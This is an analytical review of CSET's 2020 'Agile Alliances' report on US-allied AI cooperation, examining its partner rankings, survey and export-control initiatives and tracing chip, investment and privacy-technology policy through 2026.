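# "Agile Alliances": CSET's 2020 argument for a democratic way of AI

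## The report's argument and how it chose partners

*Agile Alliances*, by Imbrie, Fedasiuk and colleagues, is a policy report on how the United States could use its alliances to shape artificial intelligence (AI). The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research organization at Georgetown University in Washington, published it in February 2020. The report argues that the United States and like-minded governments should offer the world a "democratic way of AI", meaning AI developed and used in ways consistent with privacy, civil liberties, accountable government and rules-based markets. It proposes ten initiatives and names six "optimal partners" for each.

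CSET was about a year old when it published "Agile Alliances". It started with $55 million from the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker, according to Georgetown University's *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown*. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, had run the US intelligence agencies' research arm and also sat on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress created in 2018. CSET's staff pages give the authors' backgrounds. Andrew Imbrie had written speeches for Secretary of State John Kerry and advised the NSCAI. Tarun Chhabra had worked on the White House National Security Council staff. Ryan Fedasiuk studied military AI and China's efforts to acquire foreign technology, Catherine Aiken designed and led CSET's surveys, and Husanjot Chahal had worked on South Asian security. The authors were close to government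 and wrote for people in government, which helps explain the report's partner lists.

American alliances were in poor shape in early 2020. Imbrie and colleagues write that quarrels over who pays for common defense and US withdrawals from international agreements had left allies wondering whether the United States still cared much about them. Meanwhile, China and Russia were selling surveillance and censorship equipment abroad. "Agile Alliances" calls the threat digital authoritarianism, meaning the use and export of surveillance, censorship and information controls by authoritarian governments.

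"Agile Alliances" takes its main figure for the spread of these information controls, more than 100 countries, from Weber (2019), *The Worldwide Web of Chinese and Russian Information Controls*. Weber counted 110 countries, but included any that had made a single purchase or taken part in one training course, and counted press trips to China for foreign journalists as training. Democracies made up 37 percent of the total. Germany, France and Italy, all of which Imbrie and colleagues name as optimal partners, had bought surveillance technology. Only 19 countries, including China and Russia themselves, had copied Chinese or Russian laws and techniques, and just one of those was a democracy. Many countries bought equipment, then, but far fewer imitated authoritarian methods than "more than 100 countries" suggests.

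Democratic governments already had a common text to work from. AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reports that the members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, agreed with six other countries in May 2019 that AI should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, and that the people who build and run AI systems should be accountable for them. The principles are not legally binding. The OECD revised them in May 2024, and they now have 47 adherents.

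### The case for working through allies

"Agile Alliances" starts from the point that AI needs researchers, data, chips and chipmaking machines, and that researchers move between countries and supply chains cross borders. It argues that a group of countries that pools these resources will therefore do better than any one country trying to build a strong AI sector alone. According to the report, the United States can assemble such a group because it has a broad network of allies, while its rivals have few. Because allies differ in what they bring, the report argues that Washington should work with different partners for different goals.

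The support for these steps is uneven. The first is well supported. "Agile Alliances" calculates from OECD figures that the United States and its allies account for nearly two-thirds of the world's spending on research and development. This covers all fields, because nobody had a reliable figure for AI alone. The report also cites counts of AI researchers who presented at conferences in 2018, with 1,475 working in the United Kingdom, 935 in Germany and 815 in Canada.

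"Agile Alliances" mostly asserts the second step, that a coalition builds a better AI industry than a determined single country. It cites a study linking international collaboration to the quality of research, but that doesn't establish the broader claim. The report does give reasons to expect it. Markets already encourage some cooperation, such as exchanging and labeling data, but firms have weaker incentives to pay for AI safety and security, and governments can coordinate there. Allies can also plan and buy equipment together, and a joint policy carries more legitimacy than an American one.

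In the third step, Imbrie and colleagues call the alliance network a "singular asset" but only imply that China and Russia lack allies, and they report in a note that those two countries were cooperating more closely. They acknowledge that the fourth step is a premise and that they designed the study around it, so the partner lists cannot serve as evidence for it.

"Agile Alliances" sorts its ten initiatives under three verbs: defend, network and project. Defend means keeping sensitive technology from authoritarian governments by tracking leaks from research, by investment screening (government review of foreign investments for national security risks) and by export controls (rules that forbid sales abroad or require a license for them). The export controls are aimed at chokepoints, which are steps in a supply chain controlled by so few firms or countries that those few can deny others access.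 Network means pooling the allies' data, research money and people. It also includes work on privacy-preserving machine learning, which learns from data without exposing the personal records in it, and on interoperability, the ability of different countries' forces and digital systems to work together. Project means spreading democratic rules and technology to the rest of the world through common standards and digital infrastructure.

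| Initiative | Optimal partners |
|---|---|
| **Defend** | |
| 1. Prevent the transfer of sensitive technical information | Germany, UK, Japan, Canada, France, Australia |
| 2. Coordinate investment screening | UK, Germany, Netherlands, France, Italy, Japan |
| 3. Exploit hardware chokepoints | Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, Israel, Singapore, Netherlands |
| **Network** | |
| 4. Share non-sensitive datasets | UK, Germany, Japan, France, Netherlands, New Zealand |
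| 5. Invest in privacy-preserving machine learning | Canada, India, Germany, Australia, Japan, UK |
| 6. Promote interoperability and agile software | Canada, Australia, UK, Germany, Italy, Japan |
| 7. Launch a research collaboration challenge | Japan, Germany, South Korea, France, UK, Netherlands |
| 8. Develop AI talent across allies | India, UK, Germany, France, Canada, South Korea |
| **Project** | |
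| 9. Shape global norms and standards | Canada, UK, Ireland, Australia, Singapore, Japan |
| 10. Build a digital infrastructure network | Germany, Japan, France, UK, Ireland, Canada |

### The costs the authors accept

Imbrie and colleagues acknowledge that working with allies has drawbacks. Relying on allies increases both American power and American dependence, which they call the trade-off between capability and dependency. Compromise is slow and wasteful. Governments can also turn a shared network into a weapon. Their example is SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments. Washington has used it to track illicit money and tighten sanctions on Iran, and China has looked for alternatives. They recommend keeping domestic industry strong, spreading partnerships widely and having diplomats work on technical standards, though they concede that the United States can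 manage the problem but never fully remove it. They say less about how the trade-off looks to allies. An ally that saw how Washington used SWIFT might hesitate to depend on American AI.

The United States competes with its allies for AI researchers and markets, and several allied officials named industrial competition as an obstacle to working with Washington. It also has to cooperate with its rivals China and Russia on AI safety, crisis management and keeping the nuclear balance stable. As a rule of thumb, "Agile Alliances" suggests leaving room for competition that benefits everyone and limiting the kind that ends in hidden subsidies or a race to the bottom.

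The last trade-off is between safety and speed. AI systems can fail unpredictably outside the laboratory, and a government that sees AI as a source of national power has a motive to deploy them before testing them properly. So although the report is about countering Beijing and Moscow, Imbrie and colleagues want technical experts from the United States, China and Europe to agree on what it means for an AI system to be robust. They suggest low-stakes joint projects, such as summarizing each country's published safety research, as well as "Track 1.5" dialogues between officials and outside experts and "Track 2" dialogues among outside experts alone. Imbrie made a similar case in a Defense One article, "Great Powers Must Talk to Each Other About AI".

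But none of the ten initiatives takes this up. "Agile Alliances" also doesn't explain why Chinese engineers would join such projects while Washington was working, under Initiative 3, to keep China dependent on imported chips. The two aims may be compatible, just as hostile states can sometimes agree on arms control, but someone would have to decide which takes priority when they conflict.

### Scoring the candidates

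To be included, a country needed a formal security tie with the United States (a mutual defense treaty, a strategic partnership or a cooperative defense agreement) and a national AI strategy, either finished or announced. The resulting list has 38 countries and jurisdictions. Three of them, the United States, China and Hong Kong, are there only for comparison, which leaves 35 possible partners. The authors left out some other countries, including Hungary and South Africa, because they lacked the time and resources to cover them.

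Neither condition concerns democracy, so the list includes Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. CSET considered values only at the scoring stage. None of the three Gulf states became an optimal partner, and CSET did not survey their officials.

The authors rated each country on capability (AI-relevant resources such as data, talent and computing power) and compatibility (how well its interests and values fit those of the United States). They collected 84 metrics and say they used between 5 and 15 for each initiative. They combined these into a composite score and named the six highest-scoring countries the optimal partners. The weights varied by initiative, and the authors do not appear to have published either the weights or the composite scores. They print raw figures only for the top six countries, so readers can compare Germany with Japan but cannot see which country came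 seventh or how far behind it was.

"Agile Alliances" also uses "optimal" to mean different things in different areas. On technology transfer, a country scores higher for having more Chinese students (128,498 in Australia, the most of the six) and more Chinese professional associations, because the aim is to find where technology is most likely to leak. The report calls these "crude measurements" and notes that few students engage in espionage. On research and talent, a high score means that a country has a lot to offer.

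The ten lists share much the same core group, even though the report's principle is to choose different partners for different goals. The United Kingdom and Japan each appear on nine lists and Germany on eight, so those three fill 26 of the 60 places. Only the chip list omits both the United Kingdom and Germany. The lists probably overlap so much because many of the metrics are totals, such as patents, publications, data centers and diplomatic posts, which favor big countries.

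India's place on the privacy list shows that capability and compatibility can conflict. Freedom House, an American democracy watchdog, gave India 43 on a scale of internet freedom where zero is the most free; the other five countries on the list scored between 15 and 25. Neither India's AI strategy nor Britain's used the word "privacy", though "Agile Alliances" warns against reading much into word counts. But India had the most AI publications mentioning privacy or anonymity, at 7,439. Giving more weight to internet freedom might have left India off the list.

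### The survey of officials

Some of the metrics came from an online survey that CSET ran in October and November 2019. CSET wrote to 60 officials from 27 countries and the European Union, mostly in science agencies, foreign ministries and embassies. It found them through official websites, directories and personal referrals, a non-random method known as snowball sampling. Fifteen officials (25 percent) completed the 27 questions. They came from 11 countries and the EU, with two replies each from Australia, Colombia and France and one from each of the others.

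Twelve of the 15 officials said that their country considered the United States a reliable partner on AI. The remaining three, representing the EU, Germany and France, still called the United States a like-minded ally, but said that recent exchanges had been less fruitful and that current American policy raised doubts. The other French official did not share those doubts. On average, the officials rated the United States' commitment to the responsible use of AI at 7.3 out of 10, compared with 7.9 for their own governments and 3.8 for China.

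The headline figure of 80 percent gives an official from Lithuania the same weight as one from the European Union, though their influence differs greatly. The doubters represented the EU itself and its two largest economies, whose support any common democratic policy on AI would need. The officials who answered an American research center may also have been friendlier to working with Americans than the 45 who did not, although the data cannot show whether they were.

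The officials' open-ended answers are more useful than the percentages. Ten officials raised domestic economic and social worries about AI, chiefly lost jobs and privacy, while seven raised international security. In describing obstacles to working with Washington, some cited a lack of settled rules, too little money, or other priorities on their own side. Others cited the American desire to "win" against China, weak American data protection, or not knowing whom to call. All said they already worked with other countries on AI, and they most often named the OECD as the multilateral forum.

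The survey has no answers from many of the countries that matter most to the proposals. Eight of the 15 countries that appear as optimal partners did not reply, including Taiwan, which CSET never invited. Canada is the most awkward case, because it is an optimal partner on six initiatives but none of the four Canadian officials CSET contacted responded. Where the tables draw on the survey, Canada's entry is usually blank, and "Agile Alliances" does not explain how a blank affected a composite score. In the talent table, Canada has a "Yes" in a row described as a survey result, but the report does not identify who supplied the answer.

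### One table, two rankings

Investment screening is the simplest case for seeing how the missing weights could affect the results. The table for that initiative has only four rows: the value of Chinese technology investment in each country from 2016 to 2019, the net inflow of all foreign direct investment, membership in four export-control groups, and whether officials wanted to coordinate screening with the United States. Imbrie and colleagues say they also compared the first figure with the second. They do not print the result, but readers can calculate it with one division per country.

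| Country | Chinese technology investment ($ billion) | Net foreign direct investment ($ billion) | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 6.28 | 362 | 1.7% |
| Germany | 5.17 | 86 | 6.0% |
| Netherlands | 3.83 | 192 | 2.0% |
| France | 2.57 | 90 | 2.9% |
| Italy | 1.01 | 75 | 1.3% |
| Japan | 0.81 | 38 | 2.1% |

The United Kingdom ranks first by dollar value. Ranking by share puts Germany first, at about 6 percent, moves the United Kingdom down to fifth, and raises Japan from last to third. Both measures are sensible. Dollar value shows where Chinese buyers spent the most on technology, while share shows where their spending made up the largest part of the money the country took in from abroad. Which should count for more depends on what one fears, and the weights would have shown how the report made that judgment.

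The published order of the six countries follows dollar value exactly. Perhaps value dominated the score, or perhaps the columns were sorted that way. Membership in export-control groups cannot have affected the order of the six, whatever its weight, because all of them belong to all four groups. *Weights and Importance in Composite Indicators*, a paper from the European Commission's research center, examines this kind of mismatch between the weight a designer gives a variable and its real influence on a ranking. An OECD paper, *Composite Indicators of Country Performance*, warns that composite scores "can be misleading and easily manipulated". Nothing suggests that Imbrie and colleagues manipulated theirs. All six countries may well belong on the list under any reasonable weighting, but nobody outside CSET can check without figures for the other 29 candidates. A smaller country with little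 foreign investment, much of it Chinese, might have had a better claim than Italy.

CSET was careless with the numbers in its later account of the work. *Collaborating with allies to shape the trajectory of artificial intelligence*, an undated memo by Imbrie and Fedasiuk, gives the number of metrics as 34, where the full report has 84. The report's ten tables contain 89 rows, so 34 looks like a slip. The memo also changes 11 countries and the EU to "more than a dozen" allies and partners, and "nearly two-thirds" of global research spending to "more than two-thirds". CSET repeats all three errors on its website. They are small, but a busy official is more likely to read the one-page memo than the appendix on survey methods.

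The full "Agile Alliances" report calls its data "novel, if preliminary", which is about right. Fifteen replies can show that some officials in a dozen governments were open to working with the United States in late 2019, and what bothered them about it, but not what Canada or India would agree to. The scores are good enough for deciding which governments to approach first, but much too imprecise to justify leaving a country out because it ranked seventh. The larger case for alliances depends less on the replies or the scores than on where the world's chips, researchers and research money are, and it would still hold if the partner lists changed considerably.

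## Restricting China's access to technology: research, investment and chips

Initiatives 1 to 3 deal with the main routes by which technology reaches China: researchers, investment, and sales of chips and the machines that make them. Governments have acted on all three since 2020, but mostly separately, and the United States soon went further on chips than Imbrie and colleagues had proposed.

### Research and visas

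Many of the ways China obtains foreign research are legal or fall into gaps in the law, and Imbrie and colleagues think Western intelligence agencies understand them poorly. Initiative 1 would therefore start by having the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the US spy agencies, gather and analyze records of technology transfers with their allied counterparts. The governments would also standardize visa screening and agree on how to judge whether a transaction is risky.

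The most original idea is an "AI economic zone" modeled on Europe's Schengen Area, where people move freely among member states that meet common criteria. Countries that accepted shared rules on industrial espionage and technology transfer would get visa waivers or free movement for researchers, and countries that broke the rules would lose some of those privileges. No government appears to have tried this. "Agile Alliances" gives the idea one paragraph and does not explain who would decide that a country had broken the rules.

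Officials from every country that answered CSET's survey wanted to coordinate with Washington on technology transfer, but a third of them did not know whether their governments worried about foreigners working in fields with military uses. Imbrie and colleagues saw this as an opportunity for American leadership. The officials' uncertainty may simply reflect CSET's decision to write to science and foreign ministries, when the people who would know work in security services.

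The data behind the partner list are even weaker. The authors admit that their count of Chinese students is crude. It combines undergraduates with doctoral students, although they acknowledge in a note that almost no prominent case of technology transfer has involved an undergraduate. They counted Chinese professional associations by searching Google and Baidu for stock Mandarin phrases, and had not yet separated groups that pass on technology from social clubs. Screening visas on this basis would mostly stop harmless people.

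The United States did adopt a narrower visa restriction of its own. A presidential proclamation of May 2020 barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to organizations that support "military-civil fusion", China's policy of putting civilian technology to military use, but exempted undergraduates. The allies' joint measures were not binding. The G7 governments published common principles on research security in 2022, and the Council of the EU adopted a recommendation in May 2024 that member states help universities assess the risks of foreign partnerships. Neither text creates the shared data or the common visa checks that Initiative 1 called for.

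### Investment screening

Under Initiative 2, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases for security risks, would work with its allied counterparts. They would develop a shared understanding of minority stakes and joint ventures, specify which transactions threaten supply chains, and base their criteria on data. They would act jointly because a buyer turned away in one country can look for a similar company in another. Imbrie and colleagues therefore conclude that Washington should not limit itself to a select group, but they name six priorities, arguing that time is short.

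"Agile Alliances" is inconsistent about which countries wanted to take part. Its table of partners marks the United Kingdom, Germany, France and Italy as interested in coordinating, Japan as not interested, and the Netherlands as not having replied. An endnote drawing on the same survey names Australia, Colombia, the Czech Republic, Italy, Lithuania and the EU. Italy is the only country that both list as willing. Some names are missing from the table because it covers only six countries. But the endnote should also include the United Kingdom, Germany and France, and perhaps leaves them out because it lists only the keenest officials.

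Policy has still moved in the direction of Initiative 2. The EU's first screening regulation, which took full effect in October 2020, has member states and the European Commission share information about foreign investments but leaves final decisions to each government. In December 2025 EU negotiators agreed on a revision that obliges every member state to screen. CFIUS rules that took effect in February 2020 exempt certain investors from Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom from some requirements, and New Zealand joined the list in 2022. To stay on the list, a country must have a robust screening system of its own, which gives it a practical reason to align with Washington.

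The United States has since gone beyond Initiative 2 by restricting outbound investment as well. Since January 2025 it has limited American investment in Chinese chips, quantum technology and AI, and Congress wrote such limits into law in December 2025. Europe and the United States still each judge transactions by their own criteria.

### The plan for chips

Initiative 3 relies on the fact that only a few companies can carry out some of the steps in making an advanced chip. Chip factories, or "fabs", use photolithography machines to print circuit patterns onto silicon with light. Other machines deposit layers of material, etch them away and check the result. According to Imbrie and colleagues, only Japan and the Netherlands, apart from the United States, could make high-end photolithography machines. Japan was also an important source of the other machines. Companies from the United States,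 Taiwan and South Korea owned all the fabs producing leading-edge AI chips at scale. China spent more than $260 billion a year on imported semiconductors, 1.5 times what it spent on imported oil.

The figures below come from the report's table of partners. Logic chips are processors, not memory chips. The quality adjustment counts transistors instead of silicon wafers, so a modern chip factory is weighted more heavily than an old one of the same size.

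| Country | Share of world logic-chip capacity | Share adjusted for quality | Share of its chip exports going to China | Share going to the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 35.6% | 69.1% | 47.8% | 2.3% |
| South Korea | 7.4% | 4.7% | 51.5% | 1.7% |
| Japan | 6.4% | 0.1% | 37.0% | 4.5% |
| Israel | 3.0% | 7.1% | 66.0% | 17.0% |
| Singapore | 3.9% | 0.2% | 17.0% | 3.7% |
| Netherlands | 0% | 0% | 3.1% | 0.63% |

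Imbrie and colleagues wanted the United States, the Netherlands and Japan to withhold chipmaking machines from China, so that it could not make advanced chips and would have to keep importing them. The United States, Taiwan and South Korea would then agree on the terms for selling the chips. The proposal did not cut China off from AI chips, and CSET's later one-page memo likewise calls for controls on equipment and does not mention a ban on chips.

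A country that sells chips to China can threaten to stop, and Chinese customers have less reason to put up with inferior domestic ones. Refusing to sell reduces China's computing power at once, but it gives up that threat and leaves Chinese chipmakers with a captive market. Both policies require control of the equipment used to make chips.

The plan's weak point was that it needed allies to agree. Imbrie and colleagues suggest that a country may be more willing to join controls if it sells a large share of its chips to the United States. By that measure, the prospects were poor. The share of Taiwan's chip exports going to China was about 21 times the share going to the United States, and for South Korea the ratio was about 30. Half the officials in the survey were unsure whether their countries were considering tighter rules on trade in chipmaking equipment, five thought it unlikely, and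 only the Italian and South Korean officials thought it somewhat likely. The survey had no answer from the Netherlands or Taiwan.

### From withholding machines to withholding chips

On October 7, 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that licenses sensitive exports, restricted exports to China of both advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment. Its rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), required licenses for the chips, with a presumption that officials would refuse most applications. It also required Americans to get a license before helping Chinese fabs make advanced chips. The Bureau's reasons included weapons design and AI surveillance "without regard for basic human rights", so it shared the concern with digital authoritarianism, but it did not adopt the idea of keeping China as a customer. Allied companies with factories in China,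 however, would get case-by-case review of their applications for equipment.

The Bureau described the chip controls as unilateral and promised to replace them if a multilateral export-control body adopted its own. The obvious candidate was the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) and enforce them through national law. "Agile Alliances" recommends it as a forum for Initiative 3. Its appendix says that Wassenaar decides by consensus and that no single country has a veto, but these claims contradict each other, because under a consensus rule any member, including Russia, can block a decision by objecting.

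Another membership problem is that Taiwan, Israel and Singapore, half of the optimal partners on chips, do not belong. The World Semiconductor Council, another forum on the report's list, is an even odder choice because China's industry association is a member.

So the allies coordinated outside any formal body. Since 2019, the Dutch government had withheld an export license for the most advanced lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Japan put 23 types of chipmaking equipment under license in July 2023, and the Netherlands added some of ASML's older but still advanced machines that September. Neither government named China in its rules. These controls, the core of Initiative 3, came nine to eleven months after the American ones. Chinese fabs used the time to stock up. ASML reported that China accounted for 46 percent of its machine sales in the third quarter of 2023,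 up from 24 percent in the quarter before. That share also gives a rough idea of how much business the Dutch were putting at risk.

Washington then offered its partners an incentive and put pressure on them. In September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* adopted controls in line with those of "international partners" and eased licensing for countries with matching controls. Three months later, the bureau's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* extended American licensing requirements to some equipment made abroad with American technology. It exempted Japan and the Netherlands, which had their own controls, but not South Korea, Taiwan, Israel or Singapore.

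### Changes of course since 2025

The widest attempt at control came in the last days of the Biden administration. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, would have divided the world into tiers for buying AI chips and put new controls on the weights, or learned parameters, of some advanced AI models. Eighteen allies and partners were in the top tier, but Israel and Singapore, which "Agile Alliances" had named as optimal partners on chips, were not. After protests from industry and allies, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) by the American law firm Morrison Foerster. The administration formally rescinded most of the rule only in November 2026.

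NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that the decision not to enforce the rule during that interval left a loophole through which Chinese companies outside China could buy advanced chips, and that nobody knows how many they bought. On May 31, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) issued guidance telling exporters that they still needed a license to sell to any company headquartered in China, wherever it operated.

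By 2025 China had found its own chokepoint in rare earths, minerals that Western manufacturers mostly buy from China. That September the United States extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms they own at least half of. It suspended the change from November 10, 2025 until November 9, 2026 (Federal Register, 2025), as part of a truce in which Beijing postponed new controls on rare earths. Imbrie and colleagues discuss how networks can become weapons, but Initiative 3 does not account for China retaliating in kind.

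In January 2026 American policy moved closer to the original plan. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for sales to China of Nvidia's H200 and equivalent AI chips, which are powerful but no longer leading. An exporter has to certify that the sales will not delay orders from American customers, and that it will ship no more than half as much to China as to users in the United States. An American laboratory has to test samples, and the buyer has to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. Initiative 3 also envisaged terms of sale, but Washington set these alone, and most of them protect American buyers. Taiwan manufactures the H200 and South Korea supplies much of its memory, yet the rule gives neither government a say in the terms.

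Ten months later, the United States tightened its controls again with a rule aimed at Chinese companies that rent computing power in other countries. Under the rule, which took effect on November 19, 2026, exporters need a license if they know that their chips will go to a data center providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H200s. Citing the risk of diversion, the United States also requires licenses under the rule for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies there.

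Even within the US government, there was little agreement. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. An ally that wanted to match American chip policy would have had to change its own policy several times in two years.

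### Pax Silica

Pax Silica, which the State Department started in December 2025, is the closest thing to a standing coalition on chips. The Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026) dates the signing to December 12 and lists the United States, Japan, Israel, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* gives December 11 and adds the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates. The Hudson list is probably right, since it matches the *Pax Silica Timeline* (2026) from ITIF, a Washington technology think tank, with the Emirates and Qatar joining later. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announced the EU's signature on June 25, 2026, and ITIF counts 25 signatories by August.

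Four of the six optimal partners on chips signed at the start. The other two were Taiwan, which Elcano lists as a guest, and the Netherlands, so the coalition began without the main producer of advanced chips or the maker of the best lithography machines. The EU's signature only partly makes up for the Netherlands' absence, because member states issue their own export licenses.

Pax Silica also has a different purpose. ITIF describes its aim as reducing members' own dependence on vulnerable supply chains, whereas Initiative 3 aimed to preserve China's dependence. Members signed a declaration, not a treaty, covering minerals, energy, semiconductors, manufacturing and AI infrastructure. They are not all democracies, as Qatar and the Emirates were among the first to join. Membership does not guarantee trust either, since Washington put Singapore on the list of countries that need licenses eleven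 months after Singapore signed.

### China's chip supply in late 2026

Singapore is on that list because of smuggling, the largest gap in the chip controls. *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026) reports that the Commerce and Justice Departments have been investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data-center company and major buyer of Nvidia chips, since 2024, as part of a wider inquiry into diversion to China. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024. Controls on lithography machines are much easier to enforce than controls on chips, which are small and pass through many resellers. A lithography machine is the size of a bus and needs its maker's engineers to keep it running.

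Evidence from Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, also supports the half of the plan that deals with machines. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, Huawei is stuck with 5-to-7-nanometer-class manufacturing processes, several years behind the leading edge. Its tightest constraint in 2026 is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need in large amounts. Epoch estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory in 2026 and gets nearly three times as much computing from each gigabyte, which puts its computing output at around 200 times Huawei's.

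By 2028, Epoch expects the memory gap to shrink to 11-fold as Chinese production grows, while Nvidia's advantage per gigabyte rises to ninefold. Together, these would still leave a gap of about a hundredfold. "Agile Alliances" did not anticipate the role of memory, since its capacity figures cover only logic chips. South Korean companies make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, so the case for working with Seoul turned out to be stronger than the one the paper made.

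Epoch AI also track individual data centers. Their *Huawei Horinger*, updated in November 2026, estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100s, the model before the H200, and projects about 141,000 by early 2028. The current figure may make Chinese chip manufacturing look more capable than it is, because Epoch think the site runs on Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C chips, and in October 2024 the research firm TechInsights found a processor made by the Taiwanese company TSMC inside a 910B.

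China was behind before the controls began, so none of this proves that they caused the gap, but they do seem to have kept China from catching up in manufacturing. It is harder to say whether Chinese buyers will remain dependent on Western chips. Epoch AI's *Why China Isn't About to Leap Ahead of the West on Compute* predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them, because the software for domestic chips is unstable and poorly documented. When they can't, they can train on Chinese chips at a higher cost. Chinese analysts quoted by Tao (2026), in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, expect tighter controls to make powerful computing somewhat harder for China to get, but think that Chinese demand for cheap AI services may hasten a shift to domestic chips. Tao's newspaper, the Global Times, is state-run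 and has every reason to play down the controls, so the prediction that computing will be harder to get is more credible than the prediction of a faster shift. By the logic of Initiative 3, selling Western chips to Chinese customers would slow that shift.

Selling chips to China, however, could greatly increase its computing power. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. China would stay dependent, as Initiative 3 intended, but it would have far more computing power for the surveillance and military uses that the initiative was meant to hold back. Imbrie and colleagues left the terms of sale to be negotiated and never estimated how many chips the allies could sell before the added computing power outweighed the leverage.

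## Shared research, military systems, standards and digital infrastructure

Initiatives 4 to 10 cover what the allies would build together rather than what they would keep from China. Projects that needed only a little money and a few willing governments have gone furthest. Those that relied on American visas and foreign aid have done badly, because the United States has since restricted visas and mostly dismantled its aid programs.

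### Data and privacy

Under Initiative 4, allied governments would agree on how to label, store and share nonsensitive data they own, such as weather records and disease statistics. Nearly 90 percent of the officials in CSET's small survey wanted to share more data with the United States, and 75 percent named specific data their country would offer. Imbrie and colleagues suggest starting with small projects. For example, the United States, Britain and France already worked together on predicting when their C-130J transport aircraft would need repairs, and could extend that work to other aircraft or countries.

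An EU official told CSET that the EU would probably share quite a lot, provided there were rules and someone enforced them. Imbrie and colleagues hoped that the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, would help by giving several countries the same standards. They write that all six of their optimal partners fall under it, but Japan and New Zealand do not. Both have their own privacy laws, which the European Commission considers strong enough for Europeans' personal data to go there. The United States had a weaker arrangement with the EU, which the EU's top court struck down in July 2020, five months after the report came out. It was not replaced until 2023.

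Initiative 5 would avoid some of these legal problems with privacy-preserving machine learning. Suppose hospitals in Toronto and Berlin want to train a model to find tumors in scans, but neither may send patient records abroad. With federated learning, each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own scans and sends a central server only the changes to the model's parameters. The server averages the changes, giving more weight to the hospital with more patients. If training on 3,000 patients in Toronto raises a parameter by 0.4, and training on 1,000 in Berlin raises it by 0.8, the server raises it by 0.5 and sends the new model back for another round.

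The scans never leave the hospitals, but the changes can still give away something about the patients. Two other techniques hide the changes from the server:

- Homomorphic encryption allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers. The server adds up the hospitals' encrypted changes without being able to read them, and only the hospitals can decrypt the total.
- Secure multi-party computation splits each number into random-looking pieces. After weighting, Toronto's contribution is 0.3, which it might split into 7.1 and −6.8, while Berlin splits its 0.2 into −2.5 and 2.7. One server adds the first pieces and gets 4.6, another adds the second pieces and gets −4.1, and together these make 0.5. Neither server learns what either hospital contributed unless the two collude.

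If only two hospitals take part, each can subtract its own changes from the total to find the other's. Hiding the changes from each other requires more participants or deliberately added noise. Imbrie and colleagues describe the techniques as a way to work on "non-sensitive" data. This is presumably a slip, since sensitive data are the reason for using them.

The American and British governments tested the idea with a competition that offered $1.6 million in prizes for federated learning systems that could detect financial crime, predict a person's risk of infection in a pandemic, or do both (UK government, *UK and US launch innovation prize challenges in privacy-enhancing technologies*). According to the NSF's *Winners Announced in First Phase of U.S.-UK Privacy-Enhancing Technologies Prize Challenges*, 12 of the 76 technical papers entered in the first phase won prizes. Teams then built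 their systems, and in the third phase "red teams" attacked them to try to extract private information. The White House (2023) announced the final winners at the second Summit for Democracy that March and presented the contest as a way to reinforce democratic values.

The competition is about as close to Initiative 5 as any government has come, but the teams worked on synthetic data. SWIFT, the bank-messaging network, supplied the financial records. The organizers could learn which methods worked and how well they withstood attack, but not whether a health ministry would let a foreign partner train a model on real patients' records. Initiative 5 depends on such permission. Canada and India, the first two countries on the report's privacy list, did not sponsor the competition.

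### Military systems

Initiative 6 has three main parts. Allies would use the same data and accuracy benchmarks to test AI systems that do the same military job, and would agree on how robust a system must be for a given operation. They would also buy cloud computing together. The United States, Britain and Canada, for example, could put one large order out to bid and distribute the computing through credits and publicly funded research. Finally, multinational teams would write software for joint exercises, on the model of Kessel Run, a US Air Force project that develops software in small, fast steps. These teams might also use AI to write "translators" between systems that do not yet work together.

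The benchmarks require allies to share military data, which they are reluctant to do. Lin-Greenberg (2020) explains in *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* that allies usually give each other finished intelligence, such as briefings, which leaves out how they collected it. Training an AI system to recognize missile sites takes many raw images, which can reveal how good a country's satellites and sensors are. A government may also worry about what the recipient will do with the data. Turkey, for instance, may have used intelligence from the campaign against Islamic State to target Kurdish forces in Syria.

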